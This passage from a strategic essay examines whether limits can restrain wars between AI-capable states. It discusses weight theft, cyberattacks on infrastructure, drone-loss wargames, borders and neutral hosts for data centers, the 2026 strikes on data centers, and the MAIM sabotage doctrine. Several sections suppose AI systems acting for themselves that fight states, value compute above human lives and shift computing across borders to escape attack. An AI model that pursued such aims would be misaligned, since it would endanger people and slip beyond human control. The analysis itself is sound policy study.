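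Limits on weight theft would run into an old disagreement about espionage. The United States has long held that states may spy for national security but not to give trade secrets to their own companies. China did not accept this distinction, though Farrell and Glaser describe an understanding between the two governments against commercial theft that apparently reduced such theft somewhat. Weights that belong to a company but could decide a war are both a trade secret and a national security target. Under the American rule, a foreign army that stole them for its own use would be engaging in ordinary espionage.

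A rule that intruders may copy but never alter would be clearer, because the two acts differ in kind, and it would at least rule out corruption. But an intruder needs much the same access for both. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) argues that preparations for a cyberattack are hard to tell apart from spying, and James Acton's *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020) warns that a nuclear-armed state could mistake espionage for an attack on its deterrent. An AI power that found an intruder among its weights would have similar trouble telling whether the intruder meant to copy or alter them. It would also struggle to retaliate in kind if its rival were behind, because the rival would have little worth stealing.

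A state whose model has been stolen then has a reason to attack physically. Take Fearon's kind of dispute again, over something worth 100 a year, with a war that costs each side 10. A state with a 70 percent chance of winning can expect 60 a year from fighting. If the enemy copies its model and the odds become even, a settlement that follows the odds gives it only 50, and fighting is worth only 40. But the enemy may need weeks or months to put the stolen model to work, and until then the state can still expect more from fighting than from the later settlement. The most direct way to prevent the loss is to destroy the computers that would run the copy, for example by bombing them.

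Fischerkeller and Harknett saw this danger in their own theory and warned that lasting imbalances in cyber competition would shift power and tempt a declining state to escalate to armed conflict. They had gradual gains in mind, but weight theft could produce the same shift before the two sides had any chance to adjust their bargain.

### Hospitals, water and power

A defender of the line between digital and physical attack could accept all this and reply that the line is meant to protect people who have no part in the war, whoever wins it. Their cities would not burn, and they would be better off than under bombardment. A war that one AI power wins by stealing a file may even be the best kind of war they could hope for.

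Attacks on Ukraine's power supply offer some support. In December 2015, hackers whom Ukraine and the United States later linked to Russia cut power to about 225,000 customers. Workers drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. From October 2022, Russian missiles and drones wrecked power stations and large transformers, and Ukrainians lived with blackouts for months. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the hackers may have chosen a mild attack in a smaller conflict. If they had destroyed generators, as the attack in Idaho did, workers couldn't have restored power by closing switches.

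Digital attacks that disrupt hospitals give more cause for concern. In June 2024, criminals locked the computers of a company that tests blood for several London hospitals. Doctors postponed thousands of appointments and operations, and one hospital trust later said that a long wait for a blood test had contributed to a patient's death. A bomb on a hospital would have killed far more people. But the London attackers were criminals seeking money, and a limit that bans only physical attacks would still allow a military to launch a digital attack on every hospital in a country at once.

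The harm from an attack on a water system depends largely on how long the attack lasts. A city can manage for a day without pumps, but after a week people drink whatever water they can find. Most pumps need grid power, and so do hospitals once their generators run out of fuel. A long blackout therefore does much of the harm of attacking power, water and hospitals together, and a digital attack alone might cause one.

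Farrell and Glaser suggest exploring a separate rule against cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and the main financial networks. Their rule would cover even small attacks, partly because a blackout meant for one region can spread, and partly because there may be no natural stopping point after the first attack. They concede that this line would be less clear than the one between nuclear and conventional weapons.

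In a war between AI powers, the grid would be especially hard to protect because data centers use enormous amounts of electricity. A side that has promised not to bomb data centers could still try to shut them down with a cyberattack on their power supply. Large data centers usually have backup generators, so the attacker would have to keep the power off until the generators ran out of fuel. Homes and hospitals on the same grid would be without power for at least as long.

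## Sparing people and respecting borders

A war fought only through computer networks can still leave a hospital without power, so limiting the weapons does not necessarily protect people. Two older ideas are for enemies to limit their targets instead, either by destroying each other's machines but sparing lives or by keeping their forces from crossing a border.

### Losing a drone and losing a crew

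Governments often react less strongly to losing a machine than to losing a crew. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested whether having a crew aboard a downed aircraft changes the military response. He randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams, each playing the planning staff of an American air operations center. A missile from the fictional country of Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory, and the teams had 30 minutes to plan a response. Four teams were told that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three that it was a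 crewed plane and all four people aboard had died.

None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike. They proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force. Some players joked about burying the survivors. All three teams that had lost a crew recommended a strike, and two of them also sent troops into Katunia to recover the bodies.

Seven teams is a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be chance. If three of the seven had been inclined to strike regardless of the type of aircraft, random assignment would have put all three in the crewed games only one time in 35. A bigger problem is that the crewed and drone games differed in several ways. Four people died in the crewed plane, which cost $17 million, compared with just over $4 million for the drone. Price probably mattered little, since the teams that lost the crewed plane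 never mentioned it.

A survey of 158 American officers helped separate the effect of having a crew aboard from the effect of deaths. Each officer read about the loss of a drone or of an aircraft whose pilot had been killed, captured or rescued, then chose one of five responses, from doing nothing to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, the officers chose milder responses to the loss of a drone, even compared with the loss of an aircraft whose pilot survived.

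Both studies asked Americans about the loss of one aircraft, but a war on machines would destroy thousands. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated losses to provoke stronger responses, especially from states with few drones to spare. There were hints of this in the games, where three of the four drone teams worried about looking weak and one threatened to use force if it lost another drone.

Milder retaliation can also make clashes more common. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may make governments more willing to use force because it seems less risky. Defenders may also be more willing to shoot down drones than crewed aircraft. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (2025) reports that NATO countries usually try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their airspace, but that NATO aircraft only intercepted three Russian fighter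 jets that entered Estonia's airspace in September 2025.

Frequent clashes can carry more total risk than rare ones, even if each is less likely to escalate. Suppose that a clash over a crewed aircraft has a 20 percent chance of escalating and happens once a year, while a clash over a drone has a 2 percent chance and happens twenty times a year. The chance that at least one drone clash escalates during the year is then about 33 percent (1 − 0.98²⁰).

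### The strike that Trump called off

On June 20, 2019, an Iranian missile destroyed an American Global Hawk surveillance drone over or near the Strait of Hormuz. According to the White House transcript, President Trump told reporters that day, "We had nobody in the drone," and said a crew would have made "a big, big difference."

In 2019, the American military prepared to strike three sites in Iran over the loss of an unmanned drone. According to *How Many People Will Be Killed?* (Lemire, Mascaro and Riechmann, 2019), Trump asked his officers how many people would die and was told about 150. He said he called off the strike because killing them would not be proportionate to the loss of the drone. A cyberattack on Iran went ahead instead.

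The stated reason may be incomplete. According to an account in Small Wars Journal, Trump had received the estimate of up to 150 casualties earlier in the day, and he had been hearing arguments against war from members of Congress and the television host Tucker Carlson. Mark Esper, then the incoming defense secretary, later recalled that Trump had first fixated on the price of the drone and wanted to hit something worth more. According to Iran Times (2022), Esper said that Trump approved the option likely to cause the most damage and casualties, then canceled it hours later. If so, the loss of an expensive drone was nearly enough to prompt a deadly attack.

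Iran claimed that it had also held back from killing people. The commander of its aerospace force said that it could have shot down an American P-8 patrol plane with 35 people aboard but had chosen not to. An American official confirmed that a P-8 was nearby, though in international airspace, and the US Navy lists the plane's crew as nine, as Browne and Bozorgmehr (2019) reported in *Iran said it could have shot down a US plane with people*. If the commander told the truth about that choice, two hostile governments separately treated killing people as the step that would make the clash much more serious. But he made the claim afterward, when Iran had good reason to look restrained.

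### Machines that keep people alive

Unlike the Global Hawk, water pumps, power stations and medical equipment keep many people alive, and an attacker can destroy them at night without killing anyone in the attack itself.

An attack on a city's waterworks could kill more people than an attack on a crowded barracks, even if nobody is at the waterworks. An American city of a million people has roughly 1,600 residents on dialysis, which cleans the blood of patients whose kidneys have failed. Most need treatment three times a week, and each session uses electricity and over 100 liters of purified water. Most patients die within weeks if treatment stops.

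The deaths would also be hard to count in time to affect the war. After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in 2017 and left much of the island without power for months, the government counted 64 deaths. Eleven months after the storm, it raised the figure to 2,975, based on a study of how many more people had died than usual. The storm did much other damage besides cutting power, but a government at war might similarly not learn for a year that an attack on "machines only" had killed thousands.

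"Spare people" could mean killing nobody in the attack, or it could mean leaving alone every machine that people need to live. An attacker can usually tell whether it has met the narrower rule. The broader rule protects people better, but nearly every important machine serves some need, as when one power station supplies both a drone factory and a hospital.

NATO's war against Serbia in 1999 shows how an attacker can slide from one kind of target to another. In early May, NATO aircraft scattered carbon fibers over parts of the power system, causing short circuits that blacked out much of the country without destroying the generators. Engineers quickly restored most of the power. Later that month, NATO hit the power system with ordinary bombs, and Belgrade ran short of water.

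People also work inside many targets. That April, NATO bombed the headquarters of Serbian state television and killed 16 employees. A Serbian court later jailed the station's director for failing to evacuate them from a building he had reason to expect NATO would attack. A rule that protects occupied buildings gives their owners a reason to keep people inside.

An attacker could spare a data center's staff by giving a warning before the strike, like the one Szilard proposed for cities. With an hour's warning, the staff could leave, if their employer let them. The owner could copy a model elsewhere within minutes, but couldn't move thousands of chips in an hour. An attacker that wants to destroy the chips would therefore lose little by giving the warning, provided that the other side's air defenses couldn't use the hour to stop the attack.

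Automation makes the narrower rule less useful. As robots replace workers in ports, mines and farms, an attacker can destroy more of an economy without hitting anyone. In a fully automated country, an attacker could strike only machines and still starve the population.

### A power that values chips above lives

Whether destroying machines is milder than killing people depends on the values of whoever is judging. Schelling wrote that winning a conflict means gaining by one's own values, which may have little to do with how the enemy fares. A group of AI systems acting for itself might value its compute far above human lives.

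Suppose a state counts the loss of a thousand citizens as 100 and a large data center as 10. The AI systems it is fighting count a data center as 100 and a thousand of their people as 10, because they need some of those people as technicians. If each side destroys one of the other's data centers, the state loses 10 and the AI systems lose 100. If each side kills a thousand of the other's people, the state loses 100 and the AI systems lose 10.

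Each side's preferred limit is therefore the worst one for its enemy. A "machines only" limit permits attacks on machines, which the AI systems fear most, and forbids attacks on people, which they would barely notice. The experiments with discs on a grid suggest that the sides are unlikely to settle on a limit this one-sided.

The AI systems also wouldn't share the American players' reasons for restraint. Those players saw a lost Predator as "a mostly disposable asset" and felt little anger about it. AI systems might not feel anger at all, but losing the computers they run on would seriously weaken them. Like the other players after losing a crew, they would have a practical reason to retaliate, which is to stop further attacks.

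A rule against killing people would hardly limit a war between two groups of AI systems, each acting for itself, because they could destroy each other completely without killing a person.

A faction that lets AI systems decide is harder to predict. Its people want to live, but its AI systems may pursue a goal such as preserving military strength. By that measure, a computing cluster that runs the air defenses could be worth more than the neighborhood around it, and the systems might respond to the loss of the cluster by bombing a city. The faction could instruct them to put lives first, but its enemy might have no way to check that it had done so.

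| | Drones and other uncrewed weapons | All machines, between two human-led states | All machines, between a state and AI systems acting for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Differs in kind** | Yes | Partly, because destroyed machines can cause deaths later | Partly, for the same reason |
| **Both see a crossing** | Usually | Often late | Often late |
| **Answer in kind** | Yes, if both have crews or other people to lose | Yes | No, because only the state has people to lose |
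| **Resists small steps** | Partly, because losses add up | No | No |
| **Both gain** | Usually | Yes, if both can live without the machines | No, if the AI systems value compute above lives |

Enemies with opposite values might do better with a trade. The AI systems could spare people while the state spared compute, which would leave each side with what it valued most. In the Korean War, similarly, the United States did not use atomic bombs and its enemies did not attack American bases in Japan. But such a trade needs two limits, and each side would have to expect the other to think of the same pair.

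### Why armies stop at borders

Borders avoid some of these problems because the sides can respect them without valuing the same things. A border already appears on both sides' maps. It encloses most of what a government wants to protect, since people, farms and factories rarely move. An army has to cross it with soldiers and vehicles that the defender can see, and the victim of an invasion can often threaten to invade in return. A crossing is even easier to see at a coastline, as in the Formosa Strait.

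Even the players who wanted to bomb Katunia were wary of sending forces across its border. One of Lin-Greenberg's teams chose to hit a single missile site from an aircraft that would stay over the allied country. The team asked for the bodies through diplomats, partly because it thought sending troops into Katunia would be an escalation.

In the Korean War, American pilots had orders not to cross the Yalu River into China, although enemy jets took off from airfields on the other side. Some pilots crossed anyway while chasing those jets. In October 1950, two American jets attacked an airfield in the Soviet Union by mistake. The United States admitted the error and offered to pay for the damage, and the Soviet Union did not widen the war. A clear border helped both governments recognize the attack as an exception.

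Borders work less well as limits when the sides disagree about where they are. China and India have no agreed border through parts of the Himalayas. In June 2020, their soldiers fought there with stones and clubs, and at least 24 died, but no shots were fired. Both sides kept to an earlier agreement not to use guns near the disputed border.

The 2019 drone incident involved a similar dispute. "Borders are our red lines," said the head of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to a timeline from USIP, an American institute that studies conflict. An American general said the drone was about 34 kilometers from the nearest Iranian land. Territorial waters normally extend about 22 kilometers from a country's coastal baseline, so by his account the drone was well outside them. Iran's foreign minister published different coordinates and said Iran had recovered wreckage from its own waters. Each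 government could believe that it had respected the border and that the other had not.

### One system, three countries

Suppose a company trained an AI system in Canada, runs it in a data center in Ireland, and keeps a spare copy in Singapore. A cable under the Atlantic connects the data center to Canada, whose armed forces depend on the system. Canada is at war, and its enemy wants to disable the system. Ireland and Singapore are neutral.

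| The enemy's attack | Border crossed | What Canada loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Bombs the training site in Canada** | Canada's | The ability to train the next version there, while the current one keeps running |
| **Bombs the data center in Ireland** | Ireland's | The running system, until another site takes over |
| **Deletes the copy in Singapore through a network** | Singapore's, but only by code | The spare copy |
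| **Cuts the cable in mid-Atlantic** | None | Its connection to the system, unless it has another route |

The only attack that crosses Canada's border does the least immediate harm to its armed forces. The enemy could cripple the system by bombing Ireland and truthfully say that it had never entered Canada. Ireland would certainly consider itself attacked, and Canada probably would too. A limit meant to keep the war in one place would then have brought in another country.

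Canada would also have trouble responding in kind. The matching target would be a data center that the enemy uses, which might be in another neutral country. If all the enemy's data centers were at home, Canada would have to either find some other response or bomb the enemy's territory, which the enemy could call the first crossing of a border between them.

An attacker might try to avoid this problem by cutting the cable. Britain set a precedent in August 1914, when one of its ships cut German telegraph cables in the English Channel on the first full day of war with Germany. But a modern cable also carries traffic for neutral banks, hospitals and companies. To isolate the Irish data center, an attacker would have to cut several of the many Atlantic cables, and each cut would do more damage to neutral countries.

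An AI system acting for itself has no borders of its own, which makes it harder to say whose border an attack on it crosses. If its computers are in Canada, Ireland and Singapore, an attack on any of them enters a country that may have no quarrel with the attacker and may not even know what is running there. The system could also move its work between countries in seconds if it had chips available in each, entering another country's territory without anything a border guard could see.

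### Neutral hosts

Neutrality normally makes a border stronger, because an attacker that crosses it gains a new enemy. An AI power therefore has a reason to put its compute in neutral countries, and an attacker has a reason to deny that a country hosting its enemy's military systems is neutral. Data centers in the Gulf have already come under attack in 2026.

The Hague Convention of 1907 on neutral powers bars warring states from violating neutral territory. They may not set up a military radio station there or move troops and munitions across it. But the convention doesn't require a neutral country to stop them from using its public telegraph and telephone cables, as long as it treats both sides alike.

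A rented data center in neutral Ireland resembles both a public cable and a military station. It may process an Irish company's payroll on one rack and run software that picks bombing targets on the next. If Ireland treats the data center as a cable, it can rent space to both sides and remain neutral. But a warring side that sees it as a military station will expect Ireland to close it, and may attack if Ireland refuses or can't tell what each customer is running.

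Neutrality has failed before to protect a country that could not expel a warring army. North Vietnam moved troops and supplies through Cambodia, which was officially neutral. The United States secretly began bombing them there in 1969 and sent in ground troops the following year.

A government that hosts data centers can order a power company to disconnect them, which is far easier than driving out an army, as Cambodia would have had to do. The attacker can ask for this before it considers bombing, and the host can offer it to keep the war out of its territory. An AI power's data centers are therefore safe in a neutral country only as long as the host is willing to keep supplying them with electricity. An AI system acting for itself would be especially exposed, because no government would be pressing the host on its behalf.

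### Computing in orbit

Companies have begun putting data-center chips into space. The American startup Starcloud launched one in November 2025. A satellite 500 kilometers up circles the Earth in about 95 minutes and passes over many countries, none of which treats this as a border violation. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming any part of space, though each keeps control of the objects it has registered.

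Governments followed this arrangement before they wrote it down. In May 1960, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and captured its pilot, Gary Powers, and a summit between the two countries collapsed. That August, an American satellite returned photographs of Soviet territory, and no similar crisis followed. The Soviet Union had no good way to shoot down satellites at the time, and it was launching its own. The lack of a pilot may also have helped. MIT News quotes Lin-Greenberg as saying that the summit would very likely have continued if Powers's plane had been a drone.

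Destroying a computing satellite crosses no border and kills nobody, so it would respect both limits in this section. The harm would come from the debris, which threatens the attacker's satellites along with everyone else's. When Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in a 2021 test, it created more than 1,500 trackable pieces, and the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to take shelter. Two AI powers that both relied on orbital computing would share a reason not to blow up satellites, but they could still jam or hack them.

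Large-scale computing in orbit would be visible. Sunlight there delivers about 1,360 watts per square meter. If solar panels turned 30 percent of it into electricity, a system using one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, would need around 2.5 square kilometers of panels. It would also need launch sites and ground stations, which are located in particular countries.

### What cannot move

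The same is true of most computing on the ground, which is the best reply to the claim that AI powers have no geography. A model can be sent across the world in minutes, but the chips that run it sit in buildings that depend on power lines, transformers and cooling equipment. A large data center takes months or years to build, and satellites can photograph it the whole time. An AI power with most of its chips in one country depends on that country much as a state depends on its homeland.

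Suppose the system in the example has 70 percent of its chips in Ireland and the rest in Singapore. An attack on Ireland would not erase it, since the spare copy in Singapore would survive. But the attack would leave it with 30 percent of its computing power, and perhaps no quick way to get more. Geography therefore limits how much an AI system can do, even if it has little effect on whether the system survives.

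| | States with their computing at home | AI systems acting for themselves, spread over several countries |
|---|---|---|
| **Differs in kind** | Yes | Yes for each host's border, but none is the system's own |
| **Both see a crossing** | Yes for troops and missiles, less reliably for code | Only if both know where the system is running |
| **Answer in kind** | Yes, if each can reach the other | No, unless the system holds territory |
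| **Resists small steps** | Mostly, where the border is agreed | No, because work can shift from one host to another |
| **Both gain** | Yes, if neither expects a quick conquest | Only if the attacker fears the hosts and the system needs them |

If two human-led states keep their computing at home, borders become more useful as limits on a war, because the chips sit in fixed buildings inside them, along with the cities. The Formosa Strait now also protects the factories that make most of the world's advanced chips, so both sides of an AI war have another reason to care who crosses it.

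An AI system that rents computers abroad benefits much less from the same facts. Its enemy knows where to strike because the buildings have fixed locations, and the borders around them protect the system only if the host governments choose to defend it. Goldstein's proposed territory for AI systems would give it a border of its own but would also make it easier to destroy.

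## Whether data centers could be off limits

Large data centers cannot move, and satellites can photograph them, so two enemies could easily tell each other which ones to leave alone. The simplest promise would be not to attack the other side's data centers first. Anyone who proposes this now has to take into account that Iran and Russia openly attacked data centers in 2026, and that Ukraine almost certainly attacked some too.

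### The strikes of 2026

On March 1, soon after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, drones struck sites run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. AWS at first said only that "objects" had started a fire at one site in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The next day, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*, it said drones had directly hit two data centers in the UAE and damaged a third, in Bahrain, by striking close to it.

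Amazon Web Services said the drone strikes caused structural damage, cut off power and led to water damage from putting out fires, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Two of the three clusters of data centers that serve the UAE went offline. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, considers the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud providers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

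Late in March, Iran's Revolutionary Guards named 18 companies as possible targets, including American technology firms and the Emirati AI company G42, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reported that one day after the Guards threatened the American firms, Bahrain blamed a fire at an unnamed company on an Iranian attack, and Amazon declined to comment. In September, Amazon said it had lost a second Bahrain zone in April and could not restore service in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones, according to the Reuters report in The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Most customers in Bahrain had moved their work elsewhere in time, and the rest lost any data they had not copied.

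The evidence for a third attack on Bahrain is much weaker. On July 21, the Revolutionary Guards said that their cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main hub there in retaliation for an American attack on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power station. Bahrain had not responded when Daily Pakistan's *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes* (2026) appeared. The Reuters report on Amazon's September update mentions damage in March and April but none in July. Even if the claim is true, the missiles hit a hub that had been out of service for about three months, so the attack harmed the United States less than the announcement implied.

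Iran said it was targeting data centers that supported "the enemy's" military and intelligence work, according to Republic World's *Amazon Bahrain Data Centres Damaged Following Recent Iranian Military Strikes*. This is at least partly plausible. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the American military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Claude, an Anthropic AI model, but has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations. The known effects were on civilians, who lost access to banking, payments and food delivery.

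On September 23, a Russian attack on a data center in Kyiv disrupted internet access for about 100,000 households, and another attack the next day destroyed a site used by the hosting company MiroHost, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian strikes on Kyiv data centers disrupt operations*. Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026) reported that the ministry confirmed attacks on two operators' data centers and said the centers had provided internet service to Ukraine's armed forces.

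Between October 8 and 18, drones hit five data centers in Russia. Three belonged to the technology company Yandex, one belonged to Sberbank, the country's biggest bank, and one served the social network VKontakte, according to The New Indian Express' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services*. Yandex confirmed that the attack on its Kaluga site had completely disabled several modules, according to Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026). President Zelensky came close to claiming responsibility for the strikes, saying that Russia had been hitting Ukrainian data centers and that "we always respond in mirror-like fashion," according to The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*.

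### What is left of the line

Before March 2026, data centers had almost never been bombed, although there was never a rule against it. A long record of restraint can strengthen a limit, but that record has now been broken. A narrower limit might survive around the sites where companies train AI models, or around the home territory of the great powers.

The October strikes make the first of these hard to defend. The Yandex site at Sasovo houses two of the three supercomputers on which the company develops its AI models, and Sberbank's site at Balakovo was the bank's AI hub. It is less certain that Ukraine chose them for that reason. The Sasovo data center stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies Russia's arms industry, and The Kyiv Independent could not establish which was the target (*Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*). But five data centers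 were hit in eleven days, so it is unlikely that Ukraine was aiming at a neighboring site every time.

These sites are also small by current standards. Yandex built the supercomputers around Nvidia's A100 chip, which went on sale in 2020. None of the strikes hit the much larger sites where American and Chinese companies train their most capable models. A government could still treat those as a separate class, but they would be distinguished only by their size, which is a matter of degree.

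No nuclear-armed state is known to have bombed a data center inside another, but this is weak support for the second line, because nuclear-armed states very rarely bomb anything inside each other. The Gulf strikes hit American property in other countries, and Iran has no missile that can reach the United States. Ukraine did hit the home territory of a nuclear power, but Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and it acted in the fifth year of Russia's full-scale invasion. The restraint between nuclear-armed states comes from the border and from fear of nuclear war, and it covers all targets, not data centers in particular. If two AI powers were already bombing airfields on each other's soil, this restraint would be gone, and the only precedents about data centers would be those of 2026.

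The history of poison gas is the best reason not to give up on keeping data centers off limits. Armies used gas on an enormous scale in the First World War but showed restraint with it in Europe during the Second, which shows that a limit can recover after it has been broken. That recovery rested on a signed protocol and on both sides' ability to retaliate with gas.

The exchange between Russia and Ukraine is discouraging on the second point. Ukraine had stored critical data on servers in allied European countries, while Russia kept much of its important computing in a few large buildings at home. Russia therefore had more to lose if the two sides attacked each other's data centers, but it struck first anyway. It may have trusted its air defenses, or assumed that Ukraine would attack whatever it could reach regardless of what Russia did. By then both sides had been bombing each other's energy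 supply for years, so neither had much reason to expect that sparing data centers would bring any restraint in return.

The strikes also showed how effective such attacks are. A drone carrying fairly light explosives can do lasting damage to a building full of servers, and most experts quoted by The New Indian Express expected repairs in Russia to take months or years. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) described the Ukrainian strikes in November as a further burden on an AI industry already short of chips and electricity. Iran's parliament speaker and the head of its security council have since threatened more attacks in the Gulf. The security council head threatened attacks only if there was a new round of fighting with the United States, according to Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*.

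### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the ease of sabotaging data centers could keep the peace, which would be a reason not to make them off limits. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Since every state can expect this, none has much reason to try. The paper presents this as the situation AI superpowers are already in, and discusses how to keep it stable.

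The possible responses form a ladder, from the mildest to the most dangerous:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil the training data, the model's weights or the training run, so that the finished system disappoints its makers.
3. Hackers openly attack the data center's cooling or the power plants that supply it.
4. Missiles, bombs or saboteurs destroy the data center.
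5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues regard physical attacks as a last resort that states would probably not need. They want governments to explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a minor act of sabotage for the start of a war. They also want states to let rivals see enough of their data centers to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one, and to build AI infrastructure far from population centers.

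Building data centers away from populated areas would save lives if they were attacked. It would also make an attack easier to order, because a president who would hesitate to bomb a building in a suburb might not hesitate to bomb one in a desert. This is partly an advantage for MAIM, since a threat works better when the enemy believes it. But it would weaken a rule against attacking data centers, because danger to civilians is one of the few reasons to keep the rule when doing so puts a country at a serious disadvantage.

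Unlike a nuclear power, which threatens to strike back after an attack, a state under MAIM threatens to strike before its rival has attacked anyone, because it may be too late once the rival has superior AI. A promise not to strike data centers first therefore rules out the strike that MAIM relies on at its fourth step.

### What the critics say

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that MAIM works only if each side can see what the other is doing and can stop it. Both conditions are doubtful. Satellite images can show how many cooling units a site has, but not whether its chips are serving customers or training a model that would decide a war. A crucial advance might also be a better algorithm, which needs no new building. Defenders of MAIM can reply that the most ambitious projects have so far needed huge sites, and that spies can fill some of the gaps and inspections could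 fill more. That is reasonable for now, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favors deterrence over a race, predicts that better algorithms, better chips and distributed training will eventually make big data centers unnecessary.

Sabotage may also do the target too little harm, since backup copies of a model would survive the loss of a data center. One reply is that a delay is often enough. A state that loses its best site for a year loses its lead over a rival six months behind, and can expect another attack when it rebuilds. This argument is convincing when chips are scarce, as they are in Russia, and less convincing for a state that could rent replacements within a week.

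A third criticism is that hackers and insiders may no longer be able to reach a rival's project if AI makes networks very secure and surveillance very thorough. *Against racing to AGI* warns that deterrence would then depend entirely on the threat of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable because firing on a nuclear power's data center could lead to nuclear war. Hendrycks and his coauthors could answer that fear of the last step in escalation makes states more careful about the earlier ones. But this would require both governments to agree on when a project has become intolerable, and they have strong incentives to disagree.

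Data center owners are trying to protect their sites from attack. After the Iranian strikes, the UAE began to revise its plan for a 5-gigawatt AI site, according to six people cited in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. The options include spreading the buildings out, putting some underground and making them resistant to blasts. Ukraine is also moving digital infrastructure underground. This is sensible protection against drones, but if AI powers did the same, it would weaken the threat of physical attack at the top of MAIM's escalation ladder.

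### Banning only bombs

A rule that banned only physical attacks would still allow the first three steps of MAIM's escalation ladder. Rivals could spy on each other's projects and use cyberattacks to corrupt them or shut them down, so MAIM might work without physical strikes. Whether a state would keep such a rule depends on how confident it is that its hackers could stop a rival's project.

Suppose two states again share something worth 100 a year. One of them fears a rival's AI project. It expects 50 a year if the project fails and 20 if the project succeeds. Bombing the data center would certainly stop the project but would start a war that costs 15 a year, which leaves 35. Sabotage through networks starts no war and works with probability *s*. The state's choices are worth:

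- bombing: 35
- keeping the rule and relying on hackers: 50*s* + 20(1 − *s*) = 20 + 30*s*

Keeping the rule is at least as good as attacking when *s* is 0.5 or more. If *s* is 0.8, keeping the rule is worth 44 and the state has no reason to use its bombers, but if *s* is 0.3, the value falls to 29 and the state attacks.

The rule and the doctrine are therefore compatible as long as data centers are easy to hack. But every AI power has strong reasons to make its data centers hard to hack. The defenses that would keep a thief away from the model weights would also lower *s*, which would weaken the rival's reason to keep the rule.

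Inspections could partly replace sabotage as a way to make bombing less attractive. Let *t* be the state's estimate of the probability that the project, if left alone, would succeed and leave the state with only 20. Without any sabotage, the state can then expect 50 − 30*t*, which is at least as good as the 35 it expects from bombing when *t* is no higher than 0.5. If inspectors persuade it that the probability is 40 percent, leaving the project alone is worth 38. A state that refuses inspectors and also has excellent network security leaves bombing as its rival's only way to stop the project.

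### Nuclear plants, dams and hospital computers

Governments have tried before to put particular buildings and machines off limits. Three attempts are especially relevant to data centers.

| | What it covers | How anyone checks | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| **India-Pakistan agreement (1988)** | Nuclear sites on a list that each country gives the other | No inspections, only each side's own intelligence | No confirmed attack on a listed site |
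| **Article 56 of Additional Protocol I (1977)** | Dams, dikes and nuclear power stations, if an attack could cause severe civilian losses | The structures are obvious, and states may add a sign of three orange circles | Mixed at best in Ukraine |
| **Red Cross digital emblem (in development)** | Computers and networks of medical services and Red Cross organizations | A cryptographic signature that software can read | None in war |

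Before India and Pakistan made their agreement, Pakistan had feared for years that its uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta would be hit by an air raid like the one Israel used to destroy an Iraqi reactor in 1981. In the very short agreement, each country promises not to damage the other's nuclear installations or help anyone else do so. Every January 1, they exchange lists of the latitude and longitude of their sites. The agreement makes no exception for military use. It also doesn't specify weapons, so a cyberattack that damaged an installation would seem to break it as much as a bombing would.

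India and Pakistan have exchanged lists every year since 1992, including during the standoff of 2002, when about a million soldiers faced each other, and in January 2026, eight months after four days of air and missile strikes. During those four days, rumors spread that India had hit a suspected nuclear storage site in Pakistan's Kirana Hills. India denied it, and the United Nations' nuclear agency said no radiation had leaked from any Pakistani facility.

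Nobody verifies that the lists are complete, and each side reportedly suspected the other of leaving out an enrichment plant at the start. The lack of verification has mattered surprisingly little, perhaps because a country that hides a site loses the agreement's protection for it. But the two countries might have held back even without the agreement, because a strike on a reactor could spread radiation over both of them, and any strike on the other's nuclear program could start a nuclear war. Bombing a data center would not spread radiation, so a similar agreement about data centers would have to work without that fear.

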